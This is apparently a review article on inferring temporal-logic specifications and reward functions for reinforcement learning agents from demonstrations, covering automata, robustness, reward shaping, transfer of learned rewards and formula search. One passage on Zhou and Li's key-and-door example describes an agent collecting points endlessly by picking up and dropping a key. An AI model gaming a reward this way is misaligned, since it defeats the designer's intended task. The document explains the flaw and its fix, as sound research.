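# Learned formal specifications for reinforcement learning agents: inspection, adaptation and transfer

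## Objectives written as rewards and as logical specifications

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to meet an objective. The objective is usually a reward function, which gives a number for each step, and the agent tries to collect the largest total it can. A formal specification is instead a logical formula or small state machine that classifies each complete course of behaviour as acceptable or unacceptable. A person can write either kind of objective by hand, or an algorithm can infer it from recordings of an expert doing the task. Much of the interest in inferring specifications comes from robotics and control engineering, where a rule such as "always keep the speed below 4" is short enough to read and easy to change. Most experiments so far use grid worlds (mazes made of square tiles), driving simulators and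 fairly simple robot tasks.

### Agents, rewards and demonstrations

The standard model of an agent's environment is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a probability for each possible next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on earlier states or actions. A policy assigns an action to each state, or assigns a probability to each action in that state. Following a policy produces a run, which is a sequence of states and actions.

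The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected value of the discounted sum

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, the discount factor, is usually a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35. The agent does not know the transition probabilities at the start and has to learn from what its actions bring about.

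*Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) points out that a reward function has to define what the agent should accomplish and also provide rewards often enough, and in the right places, to guide the agent there. In its example, a warehouse robot carries boxes. "Move the boxes and never hit anything" is a clear instruction, but the designer of a reward must still decide how many points a delivery is worth relative to a collision, and when to award them.

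When nobody can write a good reward function, an expert can instead provide demonstrations, which are recordings of the expert doing the task. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) assumes that the expert was at least roughly maximising some reward function, searches for a function that would explain the recorded behaviour, and then trains an agent on it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, object that the recovered function is hard to interpret, so a person can neither easily tell whether it is correct nor adjust it for a new situation.

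### A task that depends on the past

A reward is Markovian if it depends only on the current state and action, and sometimes on the next state. Some objectives do not fit this form. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) introduces a small example. A robot moves about a grid that includes lava, water, drying and recharging tiles. It has to reach a recharging tile without touching lava, and if it gets wet, it has to dry off before recharging. *L*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2024) puts the task on an eight-by-eight grid where, with probability 1/32, wind pushes the robot downwards whatever it tries to do. *Learning specifications for reactive synthesis with safety constraints* (2026) reuses five demonstrations of the task from the 2017 paper.

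Suppose the state is just the robot's position. One robot crosses dry floor to the recharging tile. Another wades through water, skips the drying tile and reaches the recharging tile from the same side. The rule accepts the first run and rejects the second, but their last steps are identical, so any Markovian reward gives those steps the same value. A penalty for stepping in water would also punish a robot that gets wet and then dries off properly, which the rule allows. Worse, it would not encourage a wet robot to dry off, because the robot has already received the penalty and can still gain reward fastest by going straight to the charger.

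A policy that takes only the position as input has the same problem as the reward. At a tile between the drying tile and the charger, the right move depends on whether the robot is wet, but the policy must treat both cases the same.

One remedy is to add a "wet" flag to the state. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues count two bits of memory for this task, one for whether the robot is wet and one for whether it has recharged while wet. But this requires knowing in advance which flags the task needs, and when an algorithm learns from demonstrations, nobody has written the task down. Storing the whole history is also impractical, because with five kinds of tile, counting plain floor, there are about 95 trillion possible sequences of 20 tiles.

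Many ordinary tasks are like this. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2017), in *Specifying Non-Markovian Rewards in MDPs Using LDL on Finite Traces (Preliminary Version)*, mention closing a door after opening it and providing coffee only on request. Jothimurugan and colleagues give the example of a robot going to a place and coming back, where the value of a step depends on whether the robot is on its way out or returning.

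A specification avoids this problem because it applies to the run as a whole. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues define a specification as the set of acceptable runs of some fixed length. Equivalently, it is a function that equals 1 for each acceptable run and 0 for the rest, and an agent trained on it tries to maximise the probability of an acceptable run. A yes-or-no objective cannot express some goals, such as "run as fast as possible", though Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues answer that "win the race" will often have the same effect, since a runner who may lose at any step has reason to hurry. They also argue that a small change to the map can make a good learned reward lead the agent into lava.

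### Temporal logic

A formula is built from predicates, which are statements about one moment that are either true or false, such as "the robot is on water" or "the speed is below 4". The labelling function determines which predicates hold at each moment from the raw state or sensor data. On the grid it only has to look up the colour of a tile. For a household robot it may have to detect whether there is a cup on the table, and any error carries over into the judgement of whether the run satisfied the formula. Jothimurugan and colleagues assume that the truth of every predicate is available in every state. They call this a common assumption in the field, and without it a formula has no definite meaning.

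Linear temporal logic (LTL) joins predicates with "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", and adds words for time. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, build it from two temporal operators and derive the others:

- *next* A: A holds one step from now.
- A *until* B: B holds now or at some later step, and A holds at every step before that.
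- *eventually* A: A holds now or at some later step. This is the same as "true until A".
- *always* A: A holds now and at every later step. This is the same as "not eventually not A".

In this language the robot's task comes out as

(eventually recharge) and (always not lava) and always (if water, then (not recharge until drying)).

The formula reads almost like English, but its "until" also requires the robot to dry off eventually. It therefore rejects a run in which the robot recharges, then steps into a puddle and stops there, even though that run breaks no rule as people would state it. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues avoid this by using operators that refer to the past. Their version requires that whenever the robot is recharging and has at some time been in water, it has not been in water since it was last on a drying tile.

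The order of the words matters too. Tumova and colleagues give a formula for a robot that must avoid an epoxy floor, whose last part is printed as "not always epoxy". Taken literally, that only forbids the robot from staying on the epoxy the entire time. The intended rule is "always not epoxy".

### Thresholds, time windows and templates

Signal temporal logic (STL) extends LTL to real-valued signals such as speed or distance by adding numerical thresholds to the predicates and time windows to the operators. Liu and colleagues learned an STL formula from simulated drives towards a pedestrian crossing. One part of it, "Always[24,46] (speed < 5.55)", means that the speed stays below 5.55 from time 24 to time 46. Another part, "Eventually[20,57] (speed < 0.01)", means that the vehicle effectively stops at some moment from time 20 to time 57.

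An STL formula therefore consists of a template and its parameters. The template is the fixed logical structure, here "always between time a and time b, the speed is below c". The parameters are the numbers that fill it in, here a = 24, b = 46 and c = 5.55. *Active Requirement Mining of Bounded-Time Temporal Properties of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) distinguishes scale parameters (the thresholds) from time parameters (the ends of the windows). Formulas in logics without time windows can be divided the same way. In *ILCL*, Cho, Jang and Park (2025) write one formula as "x < 1 until y > 2" and its template as "x < θ₀ until y > θ₁".

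The distinction between a formula's structure and its parameters matters for both learning and editing. Some learning methods take a template from a person and fit only the numbers, while others also search for the structure. In editing, changing the parameters is more limited than changing the formula. Raising c from 5.55 to 7 alters a limit, but no choice of a, b and c will turn the template into the rule that the vehicle must stop at some moment between time 20 and time 57, because that rule needs "eventually" in place of "always".

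### Robustness

Whether a run satisfies a formula is a yes-or-no matter, but with numerical predicates there is also a "by how much". Robustness is a number that is positive when the run satisfies the formula and negative when it violates it, and its size is the margin. The usual rules build it up from the predicates:

| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| x < c | c − x |
| x > c | x − c |
| not A | the robustness of A with its sign reversed |
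| A and B | the smaller of the two |
| A or B | the larger of the two |
| always A | the minimum over the time window |
| eventually A | the maximum over the time window |

For "A until B", each moment in the window gets a value equal to the smaller of B's robustness at that moment and A's lowest robustness up to that moment. The robustness of "A until B" is the largest of these values.

Take a car whose speed at four successive steps is 3, 5, 4 and 2, and let the window cover all four.

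| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | |
| Margin below 5.55 | 2.55 | 0.55 | 1.55 | 3.55 | 0.55 |
| Margin below 4 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | −1 |

The run satisfies "always below 5.55" with robustness 0.55 and comes closest to violating it at the second step. Under "always below 4", the same run has robustness −1. The robustness of "eventually below 4" is the maximum of the bottom row, which is 2. The full-stop condition from the crossing formula, "eventually below 0.01", has robustness 0.01 − 2 = −1.99. So "always below 5.55 and eventually below 0.01" also has robustness −1.99, while replacing "and" with "or" gives 0.55.

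*Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) treats a value of exactly zero as inconclusive, while Liu and colleagues count it as satisfaction.

An "always" formula is scored by its worst moment, so a car that exceeds the limit by 1 for a single step scores −1, the same as a car that exceeds it by 1 throughout. Averages over many runs can also mislead. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) warn in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* that a policy can earn a high expected robustness from a few excellent runs while often breaking the rule. For example, a policy that scores 10 on half its runs and −1 on the other half averages 4.5, far more than a policy that scores 0.5 every time and never breaks the rule.

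Several methods train on robustness as a reward, but it is not Markovian. In the example, the car ends at speed 2, and that speed alone does not determine whether the minimum so far is 0.55 or much lower.

### From a formula to an automaton

Temporal logic raises the same difficulty as the wet robot example, because the formula refers to the past and ordinary reinforcement learning works on the present state. The standard solution is to turn the formula into a machine whose state summarises the information about the past needed to evaluate the formula.

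LTL was originally defined for infinite sequences. Demonstrations and training episodes end, so much of this work uses a version for finite runs. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) relies on the basic result that, for every formula in this version, there is a deterministic finite automaton that accepts exactly the runs that satisfy the formula. The automaton has a finite set of states, with one start state and some states marked as accepting. A transition table gives the next state for each current state and set of true predicates. The automaton reads a run's labels in order and accepts the run if it finishes in an accepting state. An automaton that tracks progress through a task in this way and marks its completion is called a task automaton.

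If the episode ends with the first recharge, the robot's task needs four states:

| Current state | Plain floor | Water | Drying tile | Recharging tile | Lava |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry (start) | Dry | Wet | Dry | Done | Failed |
| Wet | Wet | Wet | Dry | Failed | Failed |

Done is the only accepting state, and the automaton cannot leave Done or Failed once it enters them. The run "floor, water, floor, drying tile, recharging tile" takes the automaton through Dry, Wet, Wet, Dry and Done. Without the drying tile, the run ends in Failed. If the robot continues after recharging and could still touch lava or recharge while wet, the automaton needs a fifth state to track both whether the robot has recharged and whether it is wet.

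Training uses a combined state (s, u), where s is the robot's position and u is the state of the automaton. When the robot moves from s to s′, the labelling function gives what is true at s′, and the automaton moves to the corresponding state u′. The probability of reaching (s′, u′) is the environment's probability of reaching s′, and the probability of reaching s′ with any other automaton state is zero. This construction is the product of the environment and the automaton. A reward of 1 for entering Done is now Markovian, since the pair contains everything the reward depends on. The policy can also choose an action from the current pair alone. For example, the tile between the charger and the drying tile becomes two states, (tile, Dry) and (tile, Wet), and the policy can prescribe a different move in each. The eight-by-eight grid has 64 × 4 = 256 pairs, compared with 95 trillion histories.

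De Giacomo and colleagues draw on a proof that each policy for the product corresponds to a history-dependent policy for the original problem that earns the same rewards, and vice versa. Any standard algorithm therefore works on the product. Q-learning, for example, keeps an estimate q of the discounted reward that follows each action in each state, and after every step it shifts that estimate towards r + γ max q(next state, next action). The only change is that "state" now means the pair. There is no need to construct the product beforehand, because the automaton can run alongside the agent during training.

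A reward machine is a task automaton that also issues rewards as it changes state. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen et al., 2020) gives the example of a robot that delivers coffee in an office full of breakable decorations. The machine starts in one state, moves to another when the robot picks up the coffee, and gives a reward of 1 when the robot then reaches the office. If the robot steps on a decoration, the episode ends with no reward. In the general definition, each machine state supplies a whole reward function for the next step, so a reward machine can grade behaviour by degree, whereas a plain automaton only accepts or rejects it. Any Markovian reward can be written as a reward machine with one state. Because a reward machine has finitely many states, it cannot count without limit, so it cannot express a reward that depends on exactly how many times the robot has visited a room.

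Tumova and colleagues note that translating an LTL formula can produce an automaton exponentially larger than the formula, or doubly exponentially larger when chance in the environment requires a deterministic automaton; in practice automata are usually much smaller than the exponential bound. Large automata are hard to compute with, and Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) complain in *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* that they can also obscure the task that the formula made plain. STL's time windows require a record of how long ago events happened, so Bozkurt and colleagues add clock readings to the automaton's state.

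When a task has no deadline, discounted rewards can conflict with its specification, because discounting favours speed and "eventually" does not. Jothimurugan and colleagues describe a choice between two actions. The first reaches the goal in one step with probability one half and otherwise never reaches it. The second leads to a waiting state, from which the agent reaches the goal with a small probability ε at each step and so is certain to reach it eventually. Waiting is therefore better under the specification "eventually reach the goal". But if the agent receives a reward of 1 for every step spent at the goal, with γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, their formulas give the first action a value of 4.5 and waiting a value of about 0.74. A discount factor closer to 1 would fix this case, but for any fixed discount factor, the problem returns when ε is small enough. If the task has a fixed time limit,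 a single reward of 1 at the end of every successful run makes the two objectives agree.

### What advocates claim

The case for learning specifications rather than reward functions from demonstrations depends on what people can do with the specifications. Advocates claim that people can inspect them. Liu and colleagues write that their method provides "a clear understanding of the task", because STL is close to natural language. Inspecting a specification to check that it matches what was intended is called validation. Verification checks that the agent's behaviour meets the specification, and it can succeed even when the formula expresses the wrong rule. The misplaced "not" in the epoxy formula, which appeared in a tutorial by specialists, suggests that validating a formula by reading it is harder than its resemblance to English makes it seem.

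They also claim that people can adapt a specification by changing its parameters. When roadworks lowered the speed limit in their simulation, Liu and colleagues changed a 10 to a 4 in a speed rule that they had added to the learned formula by hand, then retrained the policy. Retraining is necessary because changing the formula changes the objective but not the existing policy.

Finally, transfer means using a specification learned in one environment or task in another. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues call specifications an "easily transferable formalism", and Cho and colleagues report that they transferred a learned constraint to a real robot that inserts a peg into a shallow hole. Their method transfers the formula, and the agent then trains a new policy under it. Showing that a formula still states the right rule in a new setting does not show that a policy would obey it there without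 further training.

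## Learned reward functions compared with specifications

### A learned reward that leads through lava

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues use a worked example to show that a small change to the map can send an agent into lava. They left the water and drying tiles out of their grid world and used maximum-entropy IRL to learn a reward for the remaining task of recharging without touching lava. This kind of IRL assumes that an expert's probability of producing a run grows exponentially with the run's total reward. The reward could use three yes-or-no features: whether the robot is on lava, whether it is on a charger and whether it is wet. With a discount factor of 0.69, an agent that maximised the learned reward stayed out of the lava and recharged. When the researchers removed one charging tile and changed nothing else, the best route under the same reward ran through lava, although a safe route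 to another charger still existed.

The cause is discounting. Suppose, using illustrative rather than learned values, that reaching a charger gives a reward of 10, touching lava gives a reward of −1, and a reward at step k is multiplied by 0.69ᵏ.

| Path | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, 3 steps | 10 × 0.69³ | 3.29 |
| Lava at step 2, charger at step 3 | 10 × 0.69³ − 0.69² | 2.81 |
| Safe, 8 steps | 10 × 0.69⁸ | 0.51 |

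When the shortest safe path takes 3 steps, it scores 3.29, and the path through lava scores 2.81. If the shortest safe path takes 8 steps instead, its score falls to 0.51, below that of the path through lava. The five extra steps cut the charger's value to less than a sixth of what it was, while the lava penalty does not increase. The rule "charge and never touch lava" gives 1 to both safe paths and 0 to the path through lava, so it ranks them correctly in both worlds.

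Changing the lava penalty or the discount factor would fix the problem. In the illustration, a penalty above 6.9 keeps the agent out of the lava however long the detour is, and a discount factor of 0.98 keeps it out when the detour is 8 steps. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues concede that another discount factor could avoid the problem, but object that if a person has to find it, the task is no longer learned automatically. The original map is also little help in choosing the penalty, because an agent that simply maximises reward behaves the same way there whether the penalty is 1 or 7.

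The comparison is uneven because an algorithm learned the lava reward, while the experimenters gave the robot the lava rule by hand. Their algorithm inferred only the rule about drying off. The example therefore supports the claim that a correct rule still applies when the map changes, but it does not show that an algorithm would have found the lava rule from the same demonstrations.

### Retuning a reward for each environment

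*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) compares a reward function to a program, the environment to its input and the resulting policy to its output. It argues that a good program should work on every input, but designers often have to change the numbers in a reward function when the environment changes.

In their example, an agent has to reach a goal without entering a bad state, such as bumping into a table, and has two routes. The scraping route passes through a bad state for one step and then always reaches the goal. The slippery route reaches the goal cleanly with probability 1 − p, but otherwise the agent slips into a bad state and stays there forever. The scraping route never reaches the goal cleanly, so the slippery route is better for every p below 1.

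Now try to get the same choice from a reward of 1 at the goal and a penalty of r for each step in a bad state, with a discount factor of 0.8. Being stuck forever costs r + 0.8r + 0.64r + …, which is 5r. Counted from the first step after the choice, the routes are worth:

- scraping: 0.8 − r
- slippery: 0.8(1 − p) − 5pr

If p is 0.1, the slippery route is worth 0.72 − 0.5r, and any penalty above 0.16 makes it the better one. If p is 0.3, it is worth 0.56 − 1.5r, which is below the other route's 0.8 − r for every penalty. Raising the penalty widens the gap, because the slippery route now has the larger expected penalty. Littman and colleagues note that rewarding the agent with more than 0.48 for each step in a bad state would still produce the right choice, but this would cause other problems.

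The failure comes from a lack of memory, and logic is only one way to supply it. Littman and colleagues explain that their specification succeeds because it adds to the state a record of whether the agent has already been in a bad state. A reward function with access to that record does equally well here. If it gives 1 for a clean arrival and 0 otherwise, the scraping route has a value of 0 and the slippery route has a value of 0.8(1 − p), whatever p is. Markovian rewards on the original state therefore need retuning, but a reward machine, like a specification, can avoid the problem.

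### Why demonstrations do not fix a unique reward

A designer who writes a reward by hand at least knows what it is meant to express. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward from behaviour, and many different rewards lead to the same behaviour. In the extreme case, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits any demonstration.

Reward shaping is a less trivial source of ambiguity. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add to the reward for moving from s to s′ the term

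γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a run, the discounted shaping terms cancel in pairs. The Φ(s′) added when the agent enters s′ is subtracted when it leaves, so over a long run only −Φ(starting state) remains. Every run from the same start therefore gains or loses the same amount, and the best policy stays the same. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) explain in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* why shaping matters when the environment changes. A learned reward often depends only on the state and action, and the shaping term then has each action's old destination built into it.

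A shaped reward can favour the wrong behaviour when the environment changes. Suppose a robot at a fork can go left to tile A and from there enter the goal, which gives a reward of 1. The discount factor γ is 0.9, and the potential Φ is 10 at A and 0 everywhere else. In the shaped reward, going left gives 9 and entering the goal from A gives 1 − 10 = −9. The discounted total is 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9, the same as under the original reward. If the left passage is then blocked, a robot that tries to go left stays at the fork but still receives 9 each time. It never reaches A, where the −9 would offset this reward. Trying to go left forever gives a discounted total of 90, while reaching the goal by another route gives less than 1.

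### When a learned reward transfers

To remedy this, Fu and colleagues proposed learning a reward that depends only on the state and putting the shaping into a separate term, which the designer then discards. They proved that if the true reward also depends only on the state, and the environment meets a mild condition on how its states connect, a state-only reward that reproduces the expert's policy is correct in every other environment. In a simulated test, they learned a reward from a four-legged "ant" running forwards, then used it to train a new policy for an ant with two of its legs shrunk and disabled. The reward transferred, but with a considerable loss in performance. The new policy scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward and −58.8 for one copied from the healthy ant without retraining.

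Restricting the reward to depend only on the state is not enough by itself, because the lava reward was also state-only. The theorem assumes that the expert maximises a state-only reward and that IRL matches the expert's policy exactly. The rule "never touch lava, however long the detour" is not a state-only reward, and a few demonstrations are not enough to determine the expert's whole policy.

Later theoretical work on how much demonstrations reveal about the reward usually assumes an expert who chooses better actions more often but gives every action some probability, so that the frequency of poor choices indicates how poor they are. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) starts from the known result that complete knowledge of such a policy determines the reward up to shaping. The effect of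 shaping depends on where actions lead, so a change to the reward that leaves the expert's policy the same in one environment usually alters it in another. Demonstrations from two experts who share a reward but act in different environments can therefore rule out false candidates that one expert's demonstrations would allow. If the environments differ in the right way, the reward is determined up to an added constant, which does not affect the best policy in any environment.

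With a finite number of demonstrations, the environments they come from must differ substantially for the learned reward to transfer. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two states, where the expert receives a reward of 1 for each step spent in one of the states. Actions have no influence on the next state in the first environment and very little in the second. Both experts therefore act almost at random, and the reward with its sign reversed fits their behavior nearly as well as the true one. In a third environment, where actions do matter, an agent trained on the reversed reward tries to leave the state that earns the true reward. Under the older theorems, which assume complete knowledge of both policies, the first two environments would be sufficient.

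Their own theorem measures the difference between the two environments as an angle θ between the sets of shaping terms that are harmless in each. If both experts are within ε of optimal under the learned reward, then in any environment at all the loss from using that reward is at most

ε / (c · sin²(θ/2)),

where c depends on the problem. With a single expert, they can guarantee approximate transfer only to environments close to the original. The bounds are loose, because for the usual model of the expert 1/c grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ). In their test on a windy grid, with between a thousand and a million demonstrations from each of two experts, transfer to new conditions improved as the angle grew.

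Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reach a harsher conclusion for rewards that may also depend on the next state. They prove that a reward learned under one set of transition probabilities has no guarantee under another, however small the difference, and that the same holds for a change of discount factor. In their example, the floor of a grid is slippery: a robot that tries to go right moves straight right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work likewise. These two rewards fit the description:

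| Actual move | Reward 1 | Reward 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight right | 1 | −1 |
| Diagonally right | 1 | 2 |
| Straight left | −1 | 1 |
| Diagonally left | −1 | −2 |
| Straight up or down | 0 | 0 |

On the slippery floor, both rewards average 1 for trying to go right, −1 for left and 0 for up or down, so no amount of behaviour observed there is enough to distinguish them. On a dry floor the robot never moves diagonally, and the best direction under one reward is the opposite of the best direction under the other.

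This does not contradict the guarantee for nearby environments, because Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour consider only rewards of limited size that depend on the state and action. It is also a worst case. Hardly anyone would write down Reward 2, and Skalse and Abate point out that an algorithm favouring simple rewards may do much better when the true reward is simple.

The practical lesson is to collect demonstrations in varied environments. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the algorithm choose the environment for the expert's next demonstration, picking the one expected to reveal most about the still-uncertain parts of the reward. They split the loss in a new environment into two parts. One shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other is a bias caused by what none of the available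 environments reveals, so more demonstrations in the same environments do not reduce it.

When Villin and colleagues tested their algorithm on 100 random mazes, 20 demonstrations in mazes it chose did as well as 100 spread evenly. The algorithm often chose mazes where the goal could not be reached. The simulated expert wanders at random in such a maze, which shows that all the tiles it can reach are worth the same. On small random environments, the researchers also measured the worst loss over 1,000 unseen cases after 100 demonstrations. The loss was 0.18 when all the demonstrations came from one environment and 0.03 when the algorithm chose among ten that differed evenly. When the ten differed unevenly, the losses were 0.24 and 0.13, respectively. These experiments used at most 49 states and a reward that is a weighted sum of known features.

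The same fix works for the lava example. If the expert also demonstrates on the map with the long detour and takes the 8-step path, that choice rules out every lava penalty below about 5.8. Learned rewards can therefore transfer when the demonstrations cover the distinctions that matter in the new environment. The same condition applies to a formula inferred from demonstrations, since the same few runs can satisfy many different formulas.

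### What a yes-or-no rule leaves out

Littman and colleagues think that rewards work best when one unit, such as time, money or energy, can measure every outcome. They see a problem with outcomes like a scuffed wall or a clean fork dropped on the floor, to which nobody knows how to assign a sensible value. A specification avoids assigning values, but it does so by treating all violations as equally bad.

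In the example of the two routes, suppose that p is 0.9. The slippery route then leaves the agent stuck in a bad state nine times out of ten, while the scraping route brushes against the table once and always arrives. The specification "reach the goal without entering a bad state" still favours the slippery route, because it offers a 10% chance of a clean arrival and the scraping route offers none. That may be right if the bad state is a fall down the stairs, but most people would rather scrape past if it is a bump against a table. With a penalty of 0.2, the reward function favours the slippery route at p = 0.1 and the scraping route at p = 0.3. Littman and colleagues count that switch as a failure, but it is the correct response to a more slippery floor for somebody who minds bumps only a little.

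Specifications also give an agent little help in learning. *Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2026) describes an agent that has to cross nine rooms by way of a middle region. The specification is correct, but part of the middle region is a trap the agent cannot leave, and an agent that counts any arrival in the region as progress may end up there. The paper's program, AutoSpec, examines runs in which training went badly and tightens the specification. It can cut the trap out of the region, add an intermediate target or open an alternative path. Every run that satisfies the tightened version also satisfies the original. But the tightened version is fitted to one building, so the agent trains on a specification that depends on its environment, even if the one people wrote does not.

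### Objectives without a time limit

A further problem affects specifications about an unlimited future. Suppose an agent must commit to one of two machines, and the specification is "the machine always keeps running". One machine never fails. The other has a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each step, so it is certain to fail eventually. The probability of satisfying the specification is 1 with the first machine and 0 with the second.

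The agent doesn't know which machine is which. If it tests each one for 10,000 steps, it has a 99% chance of seeing no failures, which leaves it no basis for choosing. Swapping the two machines changes each failure probability by only a millionth, but turns the best choice into the worst. Longer tests help with this pair, but not with a machine that fails once in a trillion steps, and the agent cannot know in advance how rare the failures are.

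The flaw barely changes a discounted reward. With a reward of 1 for each step that the machine runs and γ = 0.9, the expected total is 10 for the perfect machine and about 9.9999 for the flawed one. A specification with a deadline is nearly as robust to the flaw. If the deadline is 1,000 steps, the flawed machine keeps running until then with probability 0.999.

Littman and colleagues used a similar example to show that ordinary LTL is too strict for learning. Their standard was a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, which means that after a certain number of samples the policy will, with high probability, be close to the best. That number may depend on the size of the environment and on the accuracy and confidence required, but not on the unknown transition probabilities. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*,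 proved that an LTL formula has such a guarantee in all environments if and only if it is finitary, meaning that some fixed number of initial steps always determines whether a run satisfies it. For example, "reach the goal within 100 steps" is finitary, but "eventually reach the goal" is not.

Converting the formula into a reward does not avoid this problem. Jothimurugan and colleagues report a proof by Alur and colleagues that for some specifications without a time limit, no discounted reward has the right optimal policy in every environment, even if the reward can depend on the whole history. Many methods still translate LTL into an automaton that issues rewards and has extra parameters to set. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes these rewards as substitutes for the real objective, because they agree with the formula only in a limit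 of the parameters that no training run can reach.

There are ways around this problem, but each has a drawback. Jothimurugan and colleagues list extra knowledge that restores the guarantee, such as a lower limit on every non-zero transition probability or a map of which transitions are possible. In the machine example, the agent could work out how long to test if it knew that no failure is rarer than one in a million. Littman and colleagues instead changed the logic to geometric LTL, in which each temporal operator has a fixed chance of expiring at every step, similar to discounting. If "always" expires with probability 0.1 per step, the flawed machine satisfies it with probability of about 0.99999, and a small error in the agent's estimates has only a small effect.

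The problem is less serious for specifications learned from demonstrations than the theorems may suggest. Demonstrations are finite, and a specification over runs of a fixed length is finitary, as is an STL formula with bounded time windows. A PAC guarantee is therefore available, although it may require many samples.

### Rewards that people can read

The opacity of a learned reward function depends on its form. Advocates of specifications often describe learned rewards as opaque, which is reasonable for a neural network that turns sensor readings into a number. But a reward function can also be a program or a decision tree, which computes the number from a short series of tests, such as whether the robot is on lava.

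Zhou and Li (2022), in *Programmatic Reward Design by Example*, take the last approach. A person writes a short program, specifying which events matter but leaving the reward amounts blank, and an algorithm fills in the blanks from demonstrations. It looks for amounts under which high-scoring runs are hard to tell apart from the expert's. The division of labour is the same as when a person supplies an STL template and an algorithm fits its parameters.

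Zhou and Li use the example of a small grid in which an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The reward program has five blanks, among them the reward for picking up the key and the penalty for dropping it. If the penalty is smaller than the reward, the agent can collect points forever by repeatedly picking up the key and dropping it. Zhou and Li therefore let a person add constraints on the blanks. One requires the penalty to be at least as large as the reward, and another requires that no event earn a larger reward than reaching the goal. They report that the learned programs outperformed rewards from existing methods with only a few demonstrations, and also worked in other layouts of the same task.

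The lava reward was also not opaque, since it used three features that anyone can understand. A person could read "charger 10, lava −1", agree with both signs, and still not foresee that the agent will cross lava when the safe path grows from three steps to eight. Foreseeing that requires knowing the map and doing the arithmetic. The key example is similar, because each amount in the program makes sense alone and the endless loop becomes apparent only when somebody adds two of them together. An advantage of a rule such as "never touch lava" is that whether a run satisfies it does not depend on the length of the other paths.

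## Inferring a formula from demonstrations

### Why demonstrations do not settle the formula

A single demonstration can fit several formulas that differ on other runs. Suppose a recorded run lasts three steps and the predicate "the lamp is on" holds at each of them. *Integrating Explanations in Learning LTL Specifications from Demonstrations* (Gupta, Komp and colleagues, 2024) uses a run of this kind to show that "always on", "eventually on" and "on for the first three steps" all fit. If the lamp then goes off at a fourth step, the longer run violates "always on" but still satisfies the other two.

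More demonstrations rule out more formulas, but the formula "true", which allows anything, fits every set of demonstrations. A long enough formula can also describe the recorded runs exactly and reject everything else. Fit alone gives no basis for preferring a useful rule to either of these. Demonstrators also make mistakes, so the right formula may not fit all the runs. Every method therefore needs a criterion besides fit for choosing a formula.

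### Fewer violations than random behaviour

In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) look for LTL formulas that the demonstrator violates less than a random agent would. The formula "true" doesn't meet this criterion, because neither agent ever violates it.

A run's violation cost is the number of steps one would have to delete for the rest to satisfy the formula, with later steps discounted. For example, take the formula "always clean" and a run, starting at step 0, in which the room is dirty at steps 1 and 3. With a discount factor of 0.9, the violation cost is 0.9 + 0.9³, or about 1.63. A formula's score is the total violation cost of the demonstrations minus the expected cost of the same number of random runs, so lower is better. Shorter formulas are also better. The algorithm returns the formulas for which it found no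 alternative that was both shorter and better-scoring, and the designer chooses among them.

The search uses genetic programming. It keeps a population of 100 formulas, all of the form "always …", and recombines and mutates them over 50 generations. Kasenberg and Scheutz ran it 20 times on each of two small simulated problems.

In SlimChance, an agent can try to reach a good state but succeeds only 1% of the time. The true formula is "always good". Three demonstrations of ten steps each show an agent that tries every time and succeeds once. When the algorithm scored only the states that occurred, the formula "always false", which no run can satisfy, tied with the true one and was the only formula on the menu in most of the 20 searches. Because the states show almost nothing of what the agent was trying to do, Kasenberg and Scheutz also tried a score based on actions, which estimates the demonstrator's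 policy from the recorded actions and computes the violations expected under that policy. With that score, "always good" appeared on the menu in all 20 searches. The weaker formula "always (good now or good at the next step)" also appeared in five of them. It is longer but had about twice as good a score.

In CleaningWorld, which has 77 states, a robot with a small battery vacuums a dirty room. The true formula, "always ((next vacuum) until room clean)", requires it to keep vacuuming until the room is clean. Under both scores, the search returned "always room clean" and "always eventually room clean" every time, but never the true formula. Kasenberg and Scheutz call these arguably better descriptions, since they are simpler and lead to the same behaviour.

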